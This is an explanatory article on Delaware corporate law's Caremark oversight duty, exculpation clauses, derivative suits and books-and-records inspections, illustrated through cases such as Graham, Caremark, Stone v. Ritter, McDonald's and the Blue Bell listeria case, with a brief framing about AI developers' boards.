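# The Caremark oversight duty and good-faith reliance on experts: what Delaware law asks of an AI developer's board

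## Directors' duties and how stockholders enforce them

The Caremark duty, also called the oversight duty, requires directors and officers of a Delaware corporation to try in good faith to learn of, and respond to, serious legal and safety problems in their company. It is named after a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery decision about Caremark International, a health-care company. Directors who breach the duty can owe their company damages, but only if they acted in bad faith. A separate rule protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and experts. The best-known cases concern contaminated ice cream, a drug trial and two aircraft crashes. The same law governs the boards of several companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, because those companies are incorporated in Delaware.

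### Delaware companies and their boards

Under section 101 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, anyone may form a Delaware corporation, wherever they live. The company needs a registered office in the state but can do all its business elsewhere; Facebook, for example, has long been a Delaware corporation run from California. Under the "internal affairs" doctrine, American courts settle disputes among a company, its directors and its stockholders by the law of the state of incorporation. The doctrine does not cover outsiders, so a customer injured by the company's product in Texas sues under the ordinary law of injury and has no claim under the oversight duty unless the customer also owns stock. Companies can also change their state of incorporation, as the advertising technology company The Trade Desk did in 2024 when it reincorporated in Nevada.

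Most of these disputes go to the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. Its magistrates hear some cases first and issue reports that a judge can review. Appeals from the court go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

Section 141 of the Delaware Code requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In a large company, other people manage the business under the board's direction. Most directors have other jobs and meet several times a year. Facebook's board, for example, has included Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel. Directors choose the senior officers, approve the largest decisions and may give committees of their own members most of the board's powers. Officers and employees do the rest, so directors learn most of what they know about the company from other people.

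### Care, loyalty and good faith

Directors and officers owe the company two duties. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court described the duty of care as requiring them to inform themselves of the material facts before a business decision and to act prudently. They breach this duty only through gross negligence, which Delaware judges describe as reckless indifference or conduct beyond the bounds of reason.

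The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. A director breaches it by taking a bribe, but also by acting in bad faith, which means knowingly disregarding one's duties, even without personal gain. In *Zuckerberg*, the court repeated two older descriptions of bad faith, "intentional dereliction of duty" and "conscious disregard" of one's responsibilities, both of which depend on what the director knew.

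Directors have two protections against claims that they breached these duties. The first is the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and for the company's benefit. A stockholder who cannot rebut the presumption loses, even if the decision turned out badly. The rule covers only decisions, however, and a board that fails to oversee something has often made no decision about it.

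The other protection is the exculpation clause, which section 102(b)(7) has allowed companies to put in their charters (their founding documents) since 1986. The clause frees directors from damages for breach of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty, acts not in good faith, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. Nearly every large Delaware company has one. Since August 2022, companies have been able to extend the clause to senior officers, but not for claims that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, as the National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* (2023) explains. An officer can therefore still owe damages for gross negligence in such a suit when the clause would protect a director.

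Suppose a battery maker's plant fails a fire inspection and the inspector's report goes into the papers for a board meeting. One director skims the papers, misses the report and asks no questions. The plant burns down and the company loses $50 million. Even if a court found gross negligence, the exculpation clause would protect the director from damages. Now suppose the director read the report, understood that the sprinklers did not work and that the law required them, and kept quiet because a shutdown would hurt the quarter's results. The loss and the director's outward behaviour are the same, but the director knowingly disregarded a duty, so the clause gives no protection and the company could recover its loss from the director personally.

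### An oversight suit, from the first demand to trial

The $50 million in that example is the company's loss, so the claim belongs to the company. The board ordinarily decides whether the company sues, and directors rarely vote to sue themselves. A stockholder can instead bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Any damages go to the company. In an oversight case, the stockholder alleges either that the board made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or that it had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

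Both allegations require facts about what happened in the boardroom, which the stockholder did not witness. The stockholder therefore usually starts by demanding to inspect the company's books and records under section 220 of the Delaware Code. The stockholder makes the demand in writing and under oath, states a proper purpose, and describes the records wanted with "reasonable particularity". If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

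Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the stockholder has a "credible basis" for suspecting it. Judges call this the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. The court holds a short trial, mostly on documents, and looks for some evidence from which it can infer that wrongdoing may have occurred. It does not assume that anything in the demand is true. A stockholder who wins at this stage has shown only that there is something to investigate.

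The stockholder next files a derivative complaint based largely on the records. Before handing them over, the company may require that everything in its books and records count as part of any later complaint on the subject. If the stockholder then quotes an alarming slide but leaves out the minutes that show what the board did about it, the judge can read both.

The directors now ask the court to dismiss the suit because the stockholder never asked the board to bring it. The stockholder answers that asking would have been futile. To test that answer, courts since *Zuckerberg* have put three questions about each director in office when the stockholder sued:

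1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the board, the stockholder may proceed with the suit without the board's consent.

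The case shows how much the exculpation clause matters. Facebook's board had approved, and later dropped, a change to the company's stock that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his shares and keep voting control. The resulting litigation cost Facebook more than $20 million in its own defence and more than $68 million in the other side's legal fees. A pension fund sued to recover the money. Of the nine directors, Facebook did not argue that three could have judged the suit impartially, and the fund conceded that two others could. The fund therefore had to show that two of the remaining four could not. It admitted that it had alleged only carelessness against them, and argued that carelessness should be enough.

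The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. Before exculpation clauses existed, a strong claim of carelessness could ruin directors, so a court could reasonably doubt that they would authorise a suit. The clause in the charter removes that threat, so directors can be trusted to consider suing. The fund objected that this put an unfair burden on plaintiffs and would not deter controlling stockholders from pressing bad deals on their boards. The court accepted that the fund's rule might have benefits, but held that an impartial board may reject even a claim that would probably succeed, because suing takes time and money. The fund also failed to show that enough of the four directors were beholden to Zuckerberg, so it lost.

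This is a severe hurdle for oversight suits, which usually depend on the second question, where showing carelessness is not enough. Before taking any depositions, the stockholder must plead specific facts that point to bad faith by at least half of the board, unless enough directors are disqualified on other grounds. A rule about who controls a lawsuit has therefore become an early test of the claim itself.

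In applying that test, the court takes the specific facts alleged in the complaint as true, but not general accusations, and draws inferences from those facts in the stockholder's favour. A ruling that the suit may proceed therefore means that the directors acted in bad faith if the alleged facts and the inferences from them are right. The court makes this ruling before any witness has testified and before the directors have told their side. *Marchand* and *Clovis*, the leading modern oversight cases, are both rulings of this sort, so neither is a finding that the directors did what the complaint alleged.

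Directors usually file a second motion with the first, arguing that the complaint states no valid claim. The court again accepts the pleaded facts as true and asks only whether recovery is reasonably conceivable. If the charter has an exculpation clause, the stockholder must plead a claim against each director that the clause does not cover. An oversight complaint that has already shown demand to be futile will ordinarily survive this second motion.

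After that, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, and most suits that get this far settle. A settlement does not establish what the directors knew, and the directors might not pay it themselves. Section 145 of the Delaware Code lets a company cover directors' legal expenses in a derivative suit and buy insurance against liabilities that it could not reimburse.

The court decides what happened only at trial, on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning whichever account is more likely. Board papers weigh heavily there too. *Another "Minute About Minutes"* (Renck, 2026) describes an August 2026 ruling, *NCP v. Odfjell*, in which directors' testimony conflicted on whether a subject had come up at a meeting. The judge found that it had, because it was on the agenda and had its own slide, and a board meeting for two days was unlikely to have skipped an entire section.

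### Which records a stockholder can get since 2025

Because the complaint must contain specific facts, stockholders depend heavily on the records they can get under section 220. Courts once granted access mainly to minutes and formal board papers, but by the early 2020s, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025), they were also granting access to emails and texts, some many years old. Companies complained that inspections had come to resemble the full exchange of documents in a lawsuit.

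In March 2025 the Delaware legislature narrowed stockholders' right to inspect a company's books and records. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the new rules apply to earlier events, but not to demands made or suits pending on or before 17 February 2025, the day the bill was introduced. "Books and records" now means nine listed kinds of document. The useful ones for an oversight suit are the minutes of the board and its committees, and the materials given to directors "in connection with actions taken by the board". If a company has no minutes, a court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", but only to the extent the stockholder's purpose requires. To get anything else, such as an email between two directors or a safety team's internal memo, a stockholder has to show a "compelling need" for that particular record and offer clear and convincing evidence that it is essential to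 the investigation.

The phrase about actions taken could matter particularly for oversight claims, because a stockholder bringing one wants evidence that the board received a warning and did nothing. On a strict reading, the list may exclude a slide deck that the directors received but did not act on, although it would still include the minutes of the meeting.

Two rulings show how much the heavier burden matters. In *Robert F. Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Magistrate Wright (2025) gave a former chief executive nearly everything he asked for, but the company had failed to defend the case, so the court took the facts in his complaint as true, including those that established his compelling need. Magistrate Mitchell (2026) decided *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, in which the company did defend itself. Dayforce, a payroll software firm, had agreed to a $12.3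 billion sale to a private equity buyer. The document it sent stockholders before their vote described discussions in closed board sessions that the minutes did not record. Mitchell found a credible basis to investigate but refused the stockholders the emails and notes, because they had not proved that such records existed or were essential. They did get the financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings. Renck observes that under the older cases, gaps of this kind might well have given stockholders access to the informal records. It is hard to see how a stockholder can prove that an unseen email is essential unless someone inside the company has described it.

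Morris James (2026) points out that informal records, such as emails, were already the exception under the old statute. When The Trade Desk's move to Nevada led a stockholder to demand records, the court applied that statute, and the stockholder got only formal board papers. Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that result in 2026.

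It has become somewhat easier for stockholders to show a credible basis. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3–2, in a case about the media company Paramount, that a stockholder may support a demand with news stories that appeared after the demand and relied on confidential sources. The dissenters would have barred later evidence to keep these proceedings quick and narrow and to discourage demands made without a concrete basis. Soon afterwards, according to Skadden's *Hindsight Is 20/20* (2026), a magistrate in another Paramount case accepted a *New York Times* article as evidence and granted access to informal board materials because the article contradicted the minutes. In *Dayforce*, a contradiction in the company's own statement to its stockholders had not been enough to obtain such materials.

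## The oversight duty in Caremark and Stone

The oversight duty's requirements for a board determine what a stockholder needs to find in the company's records. Delaware judges worked out those requirements between 1963 and 2006 in three cases about price-fixing, kickbacks and money laundering, and the directors paid no damages in any of them.

### Graham and the "system of espionage"

Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment and employed more than 31,000 people. Its 14 directors met almost every month, but managers far below them set the prices of particular products. Some employees began conspiring in 1956 with rival manufacturers to fix prices and rig bids to utilities and government agencies. The company and four employees pleaded guilty to federal charges, and stockholders sued the directors for the company's losses.

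The stockholders found no evidence that any director had known of the conspiracy. They pointed instead to two orders from 1937, in which Allis-Chalmers had agreed not to fix the prices of condensers and turbine generators. Only three of the directors knew about the orders, and all three had concluded that the company had done nothing wrong and had consented only to avoid the expense of litigation. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co* (Wolcott, 1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the orders were "notice of nothing". The court said that directors could trust their subordinates, and had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage to ferret out wrongdoing", until something made them suspicious. The board had acted promptly once a grand jury investigation gave it grounds for suspicion, so the directors won.

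Wolcott did say that directors could be liable if, for example, they recklessly trusted an obviously untrustworthy employee or ignored obvious danger signs "either willfully or through inattention". Inattention is no longer enough for liability. *Graham* therefore required very little of a board before a warning arrived, but arguably required more after one than current law does.

### Caremark and the duty to seek information

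Caremark International provided treatments such as infusion therapy and growth hormone outside hospitals. Federal law forbade it to pay anyone for referring patients covered by Medicare or Medicaid, the government health programmes. Caremark paid some of the doctors who referred patients, using contracts for consulting, research or monitoring. These contracts were not illegal in themselves, but they could easily disguise kickbacks. In 1994 a federal grand jury charged that a Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million to distribute one of Caremark's drugs and had done almost none of the consulting described in his 1991 contract. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines, damages and reimbursements.

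Stockholders sued the directors, and the two sides agreed to settle. The plaintiffs first asked directors who were also officers to give up stock options, but they dropped that demand, and the settlement gave the company no money. Caremark promised not to pay for referrals and to create a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year. William Allen, the chief judge of the Court of Chancery, had to decide whether this was a fair exchange for the stockholders' claims. To do that he had to estimate how strong the claims were, which required him to say what directors' duties were. He made no findings of fact and held nobody liable.

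In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996) rejected a broad reading of *Graham*, which would have ended the matter because nobody had shown that the directors had cause for suspicion. The Delaware Supreme Court had come to take the board's role more seriously, especially in takeover cases, and a board cannot supervise a company without timely information. Federal sentencing guidelines had also raised the penalties for corporate crime in 1991, often massively, and offered reductions to companies with programmes for detecting it. Allen thought that any rational director acting in good faith would take this into account. He kept only a narrow version of *Graham*, in which directors who have no grounds to suspect deception are not at fault merely for assuming that employees are honest.

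Directors therefore have a duty to try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system, one that gives senior managers and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. Allen left the system's level of detail to the directors' business judgment and accepted that no system would catch every violation. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an "utter failure to attempt" to ensure that a reasonable system existed, would show the lack of good faith needed for liability. He admitted that this test was "quite high" but thought it would probably benefit stockholders, because qualified people would be more willing to join boards and would still have a reason to do the job in good faith.

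Caremark's directors were unlikely to be found liable under this test. Since 1989 the business had kept a guide to contracts with doctors, and lawyers usually reviewed the guide each year. It had an internal audit plan and, from 1993, a confidential ethics hotline. Its outside auditor had reported no material weaknesses in its controls, and experts had told the board that the contracts were lawful, though open to challenge. Allen approved the settlement. He called its benefits "very modest" and the claims "extremely weak".

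### The two claims in Stone v. Ritter

Allen described oversight as part of the duty of care and noted that an exculpation clause might therefore bar damages. But he also made lack of good faith, which such clauses do not cover, a condition of liability. For the next ten years, it was unclear how these ideas fitted together. Dunn, in *The Developing Theory of Good Faith in Director Conduct* (2005), described a Court of Chancery ruling about Disney that treated good faith as an "amorphous, overarching requirement" going beyond both care and loyalty.

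That lawsuit concerned a severance package worth about $130 million for Michael Ovitz, whom Disney had dismissed as president after 14 months. The directors won after a 37-day trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment (*In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*, 2006). The court gave three examples of bad faith: acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests, acting with intent to break the law, and intentionally failing to act "in the face of a known duty to act".

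Five months later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006) applied the last of these examples to oversight. Directors who knowingly neglect oversight fail to act despite a known duty, which is bad faith. Because a director who acts in bad faith is not loyal to the company, such neglect breaches the duty of loyalty. Good faith is part of that duty rather than a separate one alongside care and loyalty. Gold points out in *The New Concept of Loyalty in Corporate Law* that directors can now be disloyal even while they intend to benefit the company.

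This meant that exculpation clauses could not bar oversight claims, but also that stockholders had to prove something about the directors' state of mind. *Loyalty's Core Demand*, an article on good faith in corporation law, describes this requirement as protecting independent directors, who are liable for poor monitoring only if they consciously failed to make a good-faith effort to be careful.

Holland stated two situations in which directors can be liable:

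1. **Reporting-system claim:** "the directors utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
2. **Red-flag claim:** the directors had a system of this sort but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", which kept them from learning of risks or problems that they needed to address.

For both claims, the stockholder must show that the directors "knew that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations".

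Holland's wording for the red-flag claim covers directors who stop paying attention to their system. It does not mention directors who ignore a warning, but they too fail to act despite a known duty, and judges treat the two together. The trial judge in *Stone* had said that a stockholder alleging ignored warnings would need to plead that the board knew the company's controls were inadequate, knew that illegal activity would result, and chose to do nothing.

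Most reporting-system claims fail because of the word "utterly". A stockholder cannot win by showing that a system was poor, and almost any large company can point to a committee, a written policy or a compliance officer. *Marchand*, the ice-cream case, was an exception because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for food safety. The obstacle in most red-flag claims is the word "consciously". Board papers may show that a warning arrived, but they seldom show that the directors understood it and decided not to act. In August 2026, Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* because the stockholders had not pleaded a "bad faith dereliction of duty upon seeing a red flag".

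The failure must also have caused the company's loss. Allen listed causation as an element, although he noted that directors might bear the burden of disproving it. He added that no one could assume an adequate system would have prevented every loss. If a board has no system for hearing about workplace injuries and the company then loses $30 million to a dishonest supplier, the lack of injury reports did not cause the loss. Holland did not need to discuss causation in *Stone*, because the claim failed on other grounds.

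Allen called oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and Holland repeated the phrase. Yehonatan Shiman (2026), in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* collection, reports that perhaps the first trial of such a claim against a public company director began only in July 2025, in an $8 billion suit by Meta stockholders. *2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, finds that judges have been more receptive to oversight claims in recent years, but bad faith remains a requirement.

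### How AmSouth's directors won

*Stone* arose from a fraud involving accounts at AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches in six southeastern states. In 2000 a lawyer and an investment adviser arranged the accounts at a Tennessee branch. They said the money would build medical clinics overseas, but they were running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. At least one employee suspected something illegal, but AmSouth failed to file on time the suspicious activity reports that federal law required. In 2004 it paid $50 million in fines and penalties. FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that receives such reports, concluded that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight".

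The stockholders conceded that no red flags had reached the directors, so they could claim only that the board had utterly failed to set up a reporting system. A consultant's report showed that the board had one.

Regulators had ordered AmSouth to have an independent consultant review its programme, and the accounting firm KPMG delivered its report in December 2004. KPMG found that some parts of the programme complied with the law only to a low degree, but it also described the compliance measures the bank had in place. An officer responsible for compliance had given the board a presentation in each of the previous five years and trained the directors annually. The compliance department had 19 professionals, and a 29-year veteran of the Secret Service ran corporate security. A committee of the board reviewed the programme every quarter. In July 2003, four months before AmSouth learned that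 it was under criminal investigation, the board had approved an amended policy telling all employees to report suspicious transactions immediately.

The stockholders had incorporated the report into their complaint, so the judges could use all of it against them. Holland held that it refuted the claim. The board had approved policies, made employees responsible for filing the reports, and relied on regular updates from them. The directors were not personally liable for any failure by employees to tell the board about problems. In Holland's view, the stockholders were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

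KPMG wrote its report after the fraud, so the directors could not have relied on it while overseeing the bank. It helped them only as evidence that they had set up a system. Holland also did not have to reject FinCEN's conclusion, because FinCEN was judging whether the board's oversight was adequate, and a board can make a good-faith effort that is still inadequate.

The result is still uncomfortable, because the directors won even though their reporting system had failed at its purpose, which is to inform the board. The trial judge had described *Stone* as a case in which "information was not reaching the board because of ineffective internal controls". Annual "high-level" presentations are good evidence that a board made some effort, but much weaker evidence that it understood how money laundering might get past the bank's staff.

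### Bad faith and gross negligence

Holland repeated *Disney*'s statement that bad faith is "qualitatively different from, and more culpable than" gross negligence. The difference depends on what the directors knew, so a board with a worse oversight system can be better protected from liability because its directors may know less.

Suppose a ferry company must by law inspect its hulls every year. A ferry with a cracked hull sinks, and the company loses $80 million. The board had asked for quarterly safety reports, but no director noticed that the reports gave only the number of inspections and not what the inspectors had found. This was a weak system, and a court might call the directors grossly negligent. But the exculpation clause protects them from damages because they had tried to inform themselves. AmSouth's directors were in much the same position.

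Now suppose the board had no system for overseeing safety. No committee dealt with it, managers had no instructions to report on it, and it never came up at a meeting. For Allen, such an utter failure would establish a lack of good faith. Holland also required proof that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A judge could probably infer that knowledge here, since it is hard to believe that the directors of a ferry company did not know they should hear about safety. They could still argue at trial that they had honestly misunderstood their role.

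In the last case, the company has a safety committee and detailed monthly reports. An auditor tells the board that inspectors have been signing certificates without looking at the hulls. The directors agree that the reports are worthless but put off acting until the busy summer season ends. This system is the best of the three on paper, but these directors are the most exposed to liability because they knew it was not working.

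An oversight failure is only one way to prove bad faith. Robert J. Rhee's *A Theory of Corporate Bad Faith* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, distinguishes four forms: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of law, violation of the oversight duty, and corporate waste, which means giving away the company's assets for almost nothing in return. Rhee treats each as a distinct legal theory, but the same facts can support more than one. If the ferry directors kept the boats sailing knowing that the required inspections had not happened, a stockholder could also accuse them of knowingly breaking the law, the theory Rhee associates with *Massey*, a case about a mining company. That claim would not require a fault in the reporting system.

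### Officers' duties after McDonald's

Until 2023 no Delaware decision had expressly applied the oversight duty to officers, according to Goodwin (2023). *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery, was the first. Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019, for allowing a culture to develop that condoned sexual harassment. Fairhurst asked the court to dismiss the claim, and in January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused.

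Young Conaway's *Distressed Governance Tracker* (2023) explains that Laster drew on precedents from Delaware and elsewhere and on theories of agency and accountability. Directors must oversee the whole business, while an officer's duty may cover only the officer's own area. Within that area, officers must look out for red flags and report them "up the chain", in the words of the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They may also have to report a problem outside their area if the warning is especially "egregious". The ferry company's head of maintenance would have to tell a superior or the board about the false certificates, but would not have to look for errors in the company's accounts. Like directors, officers breach the oversight duty only if they act in bad faith.

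On 1 March 2023 Laster dismissed the stockholders' claims against the McDonald's directors because, as JD Supra reports, the complaint did not support an inference that they had responded to the red flags in bad faith. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) gives the other ground in its title. The stockholders had never asked the board to sue Fairhurst and could not show that asking would have been futile. Laster therefore dismissed the claim against Fairhurst as well, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, although he had already held that the claim was legally valid. Officers now owe the oversight duty, but the directors decide whether the company enforces it unless stockholders can disqualify at least half of the board.

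## Mission-critical risk in Marchand v. Barnhill

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a reporting-system claim to proceed against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Lawyers took from the decision the term "mission critical", for a risk so central to a business that the board itself must have a system for hearing about it. In 2026 the suit became the first oversight case to go through a full trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

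### The listeria outbreak

Blue Bell started in Brenham, Texas, in 1907 and made almost nothing but ice cream. By 2014, according to *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Slights, 2018), it was selling in 23 states, had annual revenue of more than $700 million and ran plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama. Paul Kruse, the third generation of his family to lead the company, was its chief executive and, from 2014, its chairman. His cousin Greg Bridges was in charge of the plants. Both were directors, as were Kruse's uncle, another cousin and three current or retired Blue Bell managers. Another director had written a biography of Kruse's father.

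*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) recounts the stockholder's allegations that the company's managers received years of warnings. In July 2009 inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping from a pipe into empty ice cream cartons. In 2010 they found another drip at the same plant, along with torn ingredient containers and a spider's web near the ingredients. Alabama's health department reported dripping pipes, standing water and an uncapped fruit tank on visits between 2011 and 2013. In March 2012 inspectors in Oklahoma cited the company for failing to protect food from contamination.

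Blue Bell's own tests were more worrying, with five positive for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Some of these results came from an outside laboratory that tested consecutive samples. One species, *Listeria monocytogenes*, causes an infection that kills about 260 Americans a year. In April 2014 the Oklahoma plant also recorded three coliform counts above the legal limit of 20 units per millilitre, the highest being 105. Coliforms are usually harmless, but high counts can mean a plant is dirty.

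Slights recorded details that make these warnings look less alarming. Blue Bell fixed the 2009 drip the same day, and two inspections of the Texas plant in 2012 found nothing seriously wrong. The positive tests from 2013 and 2014 were for listeria in general, which includes harmless species. The FDA later noted that the company had found it on surfaces that did not touch food.

The board met every month, but its minutes for 2014 contain nothing about listeria. In April, three months after the outside laboratory reported two positive samples, the directors heard about "a good report" from the state environmental regulator. In June Bridges told them about training grants and an oven overhaul. In September he said a recent audit by Silliker, the company's outside sanitation auditor, "went well", and in October that the company had "scored well on recent third party audits".

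In early February 2015, South Carolina health officials found the dangerous species of listeria in a routine sample of Blue Bell products. Texas officials told the company on 13 February that they had found it too. The board met on 19 February, and the minutes again do not mention listeria. Blue Bell began a limited recall a few days later. On 25 February the directors heard that the FDA and Texas inspectors were working on the recall and that more information would follow. In March, after officials had linked infections in Kansas to Blue Bell, the board passed a resolution supporting Kruse and his managers and encouraging them to make "wholesome" products. Strine criticised the directors for leaving the response to management when they could have held emergency meetings.

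On 20 April Blue Bell recalled all its products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention traced ten infections to its ice cream, and three of the ten people died. With its plants shut, the company laid off 37% of its 3,900 workers and came close to collapse. It survived because Moo Partners, a private equity fund, provided a $125 million credit facility. In return, Moo received the right to buy 42% of the company for $100 million and to appoint a director with a third of the board's votes.

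In 2020 Blue Bell agreed to plead guilty to two misdemeanours for shipping contaminated ice cream and to pay more than $19 million, according to Claims Journal's *Blue Bell Pleads In Ice Cream Listeria Case; Ex-CEO Charged* (2020). Prosecutors charged Kruse with seven felonies for allegedly concealing what the company knew, which he denied. He later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a fine.

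### Why the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim

Jack Marchand, who owned 29 shares in Blue Bell's holding company, inspected its records under section 220 and filed a derivative suit in August 2017. He alleged that Kruse and Bridges, as officers, had knowingly disregarded the risk of contamination, and that the directors had failed to set up any system for overseeing food safety. In September 2018 Vice Chancellor Slights dismissed both claims because Marchand had not shown that it would have been futile to ask the board to sue.

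On the claim against the directors, Slights relied on the word "utterly" in *Stone*, quoting a dictionary to show that it meant a total failure. Blue Bell had some controls. Federal rules require food manufacturers to analyse hazards, write a safety plan and monitor how well it works, and Marchand did not allege that Blue Bell lacked any system they required. The company had a sanitation manual, staff training and a procedure for investigating complaints, and it paid an outside laboratory and an outside auditor to look for contamination. Bridges reported to Kruse, and both men regularly told the board about operations.

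Marchand replied that no board committee was responsible for health and sanitation. Slights knew of no authority requiring a committee for every risk. In his view, Marchand was attacking "the effectiveness of monitoring and reporting controls in particular instances" and not their existence. *Stone* had settled that directors are not liable merely because their system failed.

Marchand could not easily have claimed instead that the board ignored red flags, because he alleged that managers had kept the bad news from the directors. Slights wrote that he could not tell whether Marchand even meant to bring such a claim.

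Less than three months earlier, Slights had allowed a different suit over the same outbreak to go ahead. Investors in the partnership that ran the ice-cream business had sued its general partner, the Blue Bell company that managed it. The partnership agreement required the general partner to use its "best efforts" to follow sound industry practice. Slights thought the investors had alleged enough to show a breach of that promise, which he compared to a negligence standard. Both suits concerned the same dirty plants, but Marchand had to show bad faith.

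The claim against Kruse and Bridges failed because Slights found that Marchand had cast doubt on the impartiality of directors with only seven of the board's 15 votes, and he needed eight. Moo's director had five votes, and the other ten directors had one each.

### What the board lacked

In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed both rulings. Chief Justice Strine, writing for the court, agreed that judges should not ask after the event how well a board's system worked. He disagreed with Slights about whose system mattered. The manuals, tests and audits informed Blue Bell's managers, but Allen had defined the duty in *Caremark* as ensuring that information reaches the board as well. Strine therefore looked for anything that would regularly have carried news about food safety from the managers to the directors. On the facts that Marchand alleged, Blue Bell lacked all of the following:

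- a committee of the board that dealt with food safety;
- a rule or routine requiring managers to give the board food-safety reports, or summaries of them;
- regular time on the board's agenda for food safety, such as once a quarter or twice a year;
- any sign in the minutes that bad news about food safety had reached the directors, although managers had passed on good news.

Strine wrote that directors have "great discretion" to design an oversight system that suits their company and industry, as long as they make a good-faith effort to have one. He did not say that a board needs all of these measures, or any particular one. He noted that when boards win oversight cases, they usually do so by showing that they had a relevant committee, regular reports on the risk in question, or outside monitors whom the board itself used. A food-safety committee that met twice a year might therefore have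 been enough to get Marchand's claim against the directors dismissed, even if its members had understood little about bacteria.

The directors argued that Blue Bell had complied with food regulations and that government inspectors regularly visited its plants. Strine answered that such rules are "not typically directed at the board". A company can keep a written safety plan, train its staff and pass most of its inspections without any director hearing about it. This compliance showed that managers had followed some standard requirements, at least "in a nominal way", but not that the directors had tried to inform themselves.

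The directors also argued that managers regularly reported to them on "operational issues". Strine answered that managers at any company are likely to mention operations at every board meeting, so if that were enough, no board could ever fail the test and *Caremark* would be "a chimera". AmSouth's directors had also relied on reports from managers, but those reports were about money laundering and arrived every year whether the news was good or bad. At Blue Bell, Kruse and Bridges chose what to mention, and because they were responsible for the plants, they had the most to lose from telling the board that the plants were dirty.

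Strine counted the remark about the Silliker audit, recorded in the minutes from autumn 2014, as the board's only discussion of food safety before the recall. The October remark about audits may have been another, but it is unclear from the minutes what those audits covered. Either way, the directors received a sentence or two of good news in a year when ten listeria tests had come back positive.

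Much of this reasoning depends on omissions from the minutes. The court drew inferences in Marchand's favour, so it assumed that a subject missing from the minutes had not come up. The directors might have discussed sanitation every month without anyone writing it down. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) therefore concluded that boards should document their oversight well enough to prove it later.

The Supreme Court also revived the claim against Kruse and Bridges as officers. The result depended on whether one director, W.J. Rankin, was independent of Kruse. Rankin was a retired finance chief whom Kruse's father had hired as an assistant in 1981, and the Kruse family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 and got a college building named after him. Slights had considered Rankin independent because he once voted against letting Kruse remain both chairman and chief executive. Strine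 thought it would be much harder for Rankin to sue a friend than to vote against him on that question.

### Mission-critical risks

Strine called food safety at Blue Bell "essential and mission critical", but he used the phrase only once and did not define it. He described the same idea in other words, writing of the company's "central compliance risks", of an issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", and of its "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue". Food safety at Blue Bell fitted all of these descriptions. A company that sells only ice cream cannot survive if customers think the ice cream is dangerous. The law also regulated the risk closely, and customers could die if the company managed it badly. Strine therefore did not need to decide whether a risk with only some of these features would count as mission critical.

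Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision had changed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) described it as an application of *Caremark* that emphasised the most important risks, not a "sea change". Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) read the court as faulting the directors for not taking more proactive and specific steps on food safety, which sounds more demanding. Charles Elson, a retired law professor who now sits on Blue Bell's board, said in Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) that *Caremark* had set the bar so high that no one expected a board to be caught until *Marchand* appeared.

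Jones Day is right about the formal test. Strine quoted *Caremark* and *Stone* throughout, called the standard "tough" for plaintiffs, and approvingly cited the dismissal of a suit against the directors of General Motors (GM), whose customers had also died. The GM stockholders had complained only that the company should have had a better system for reporting risks to the board.

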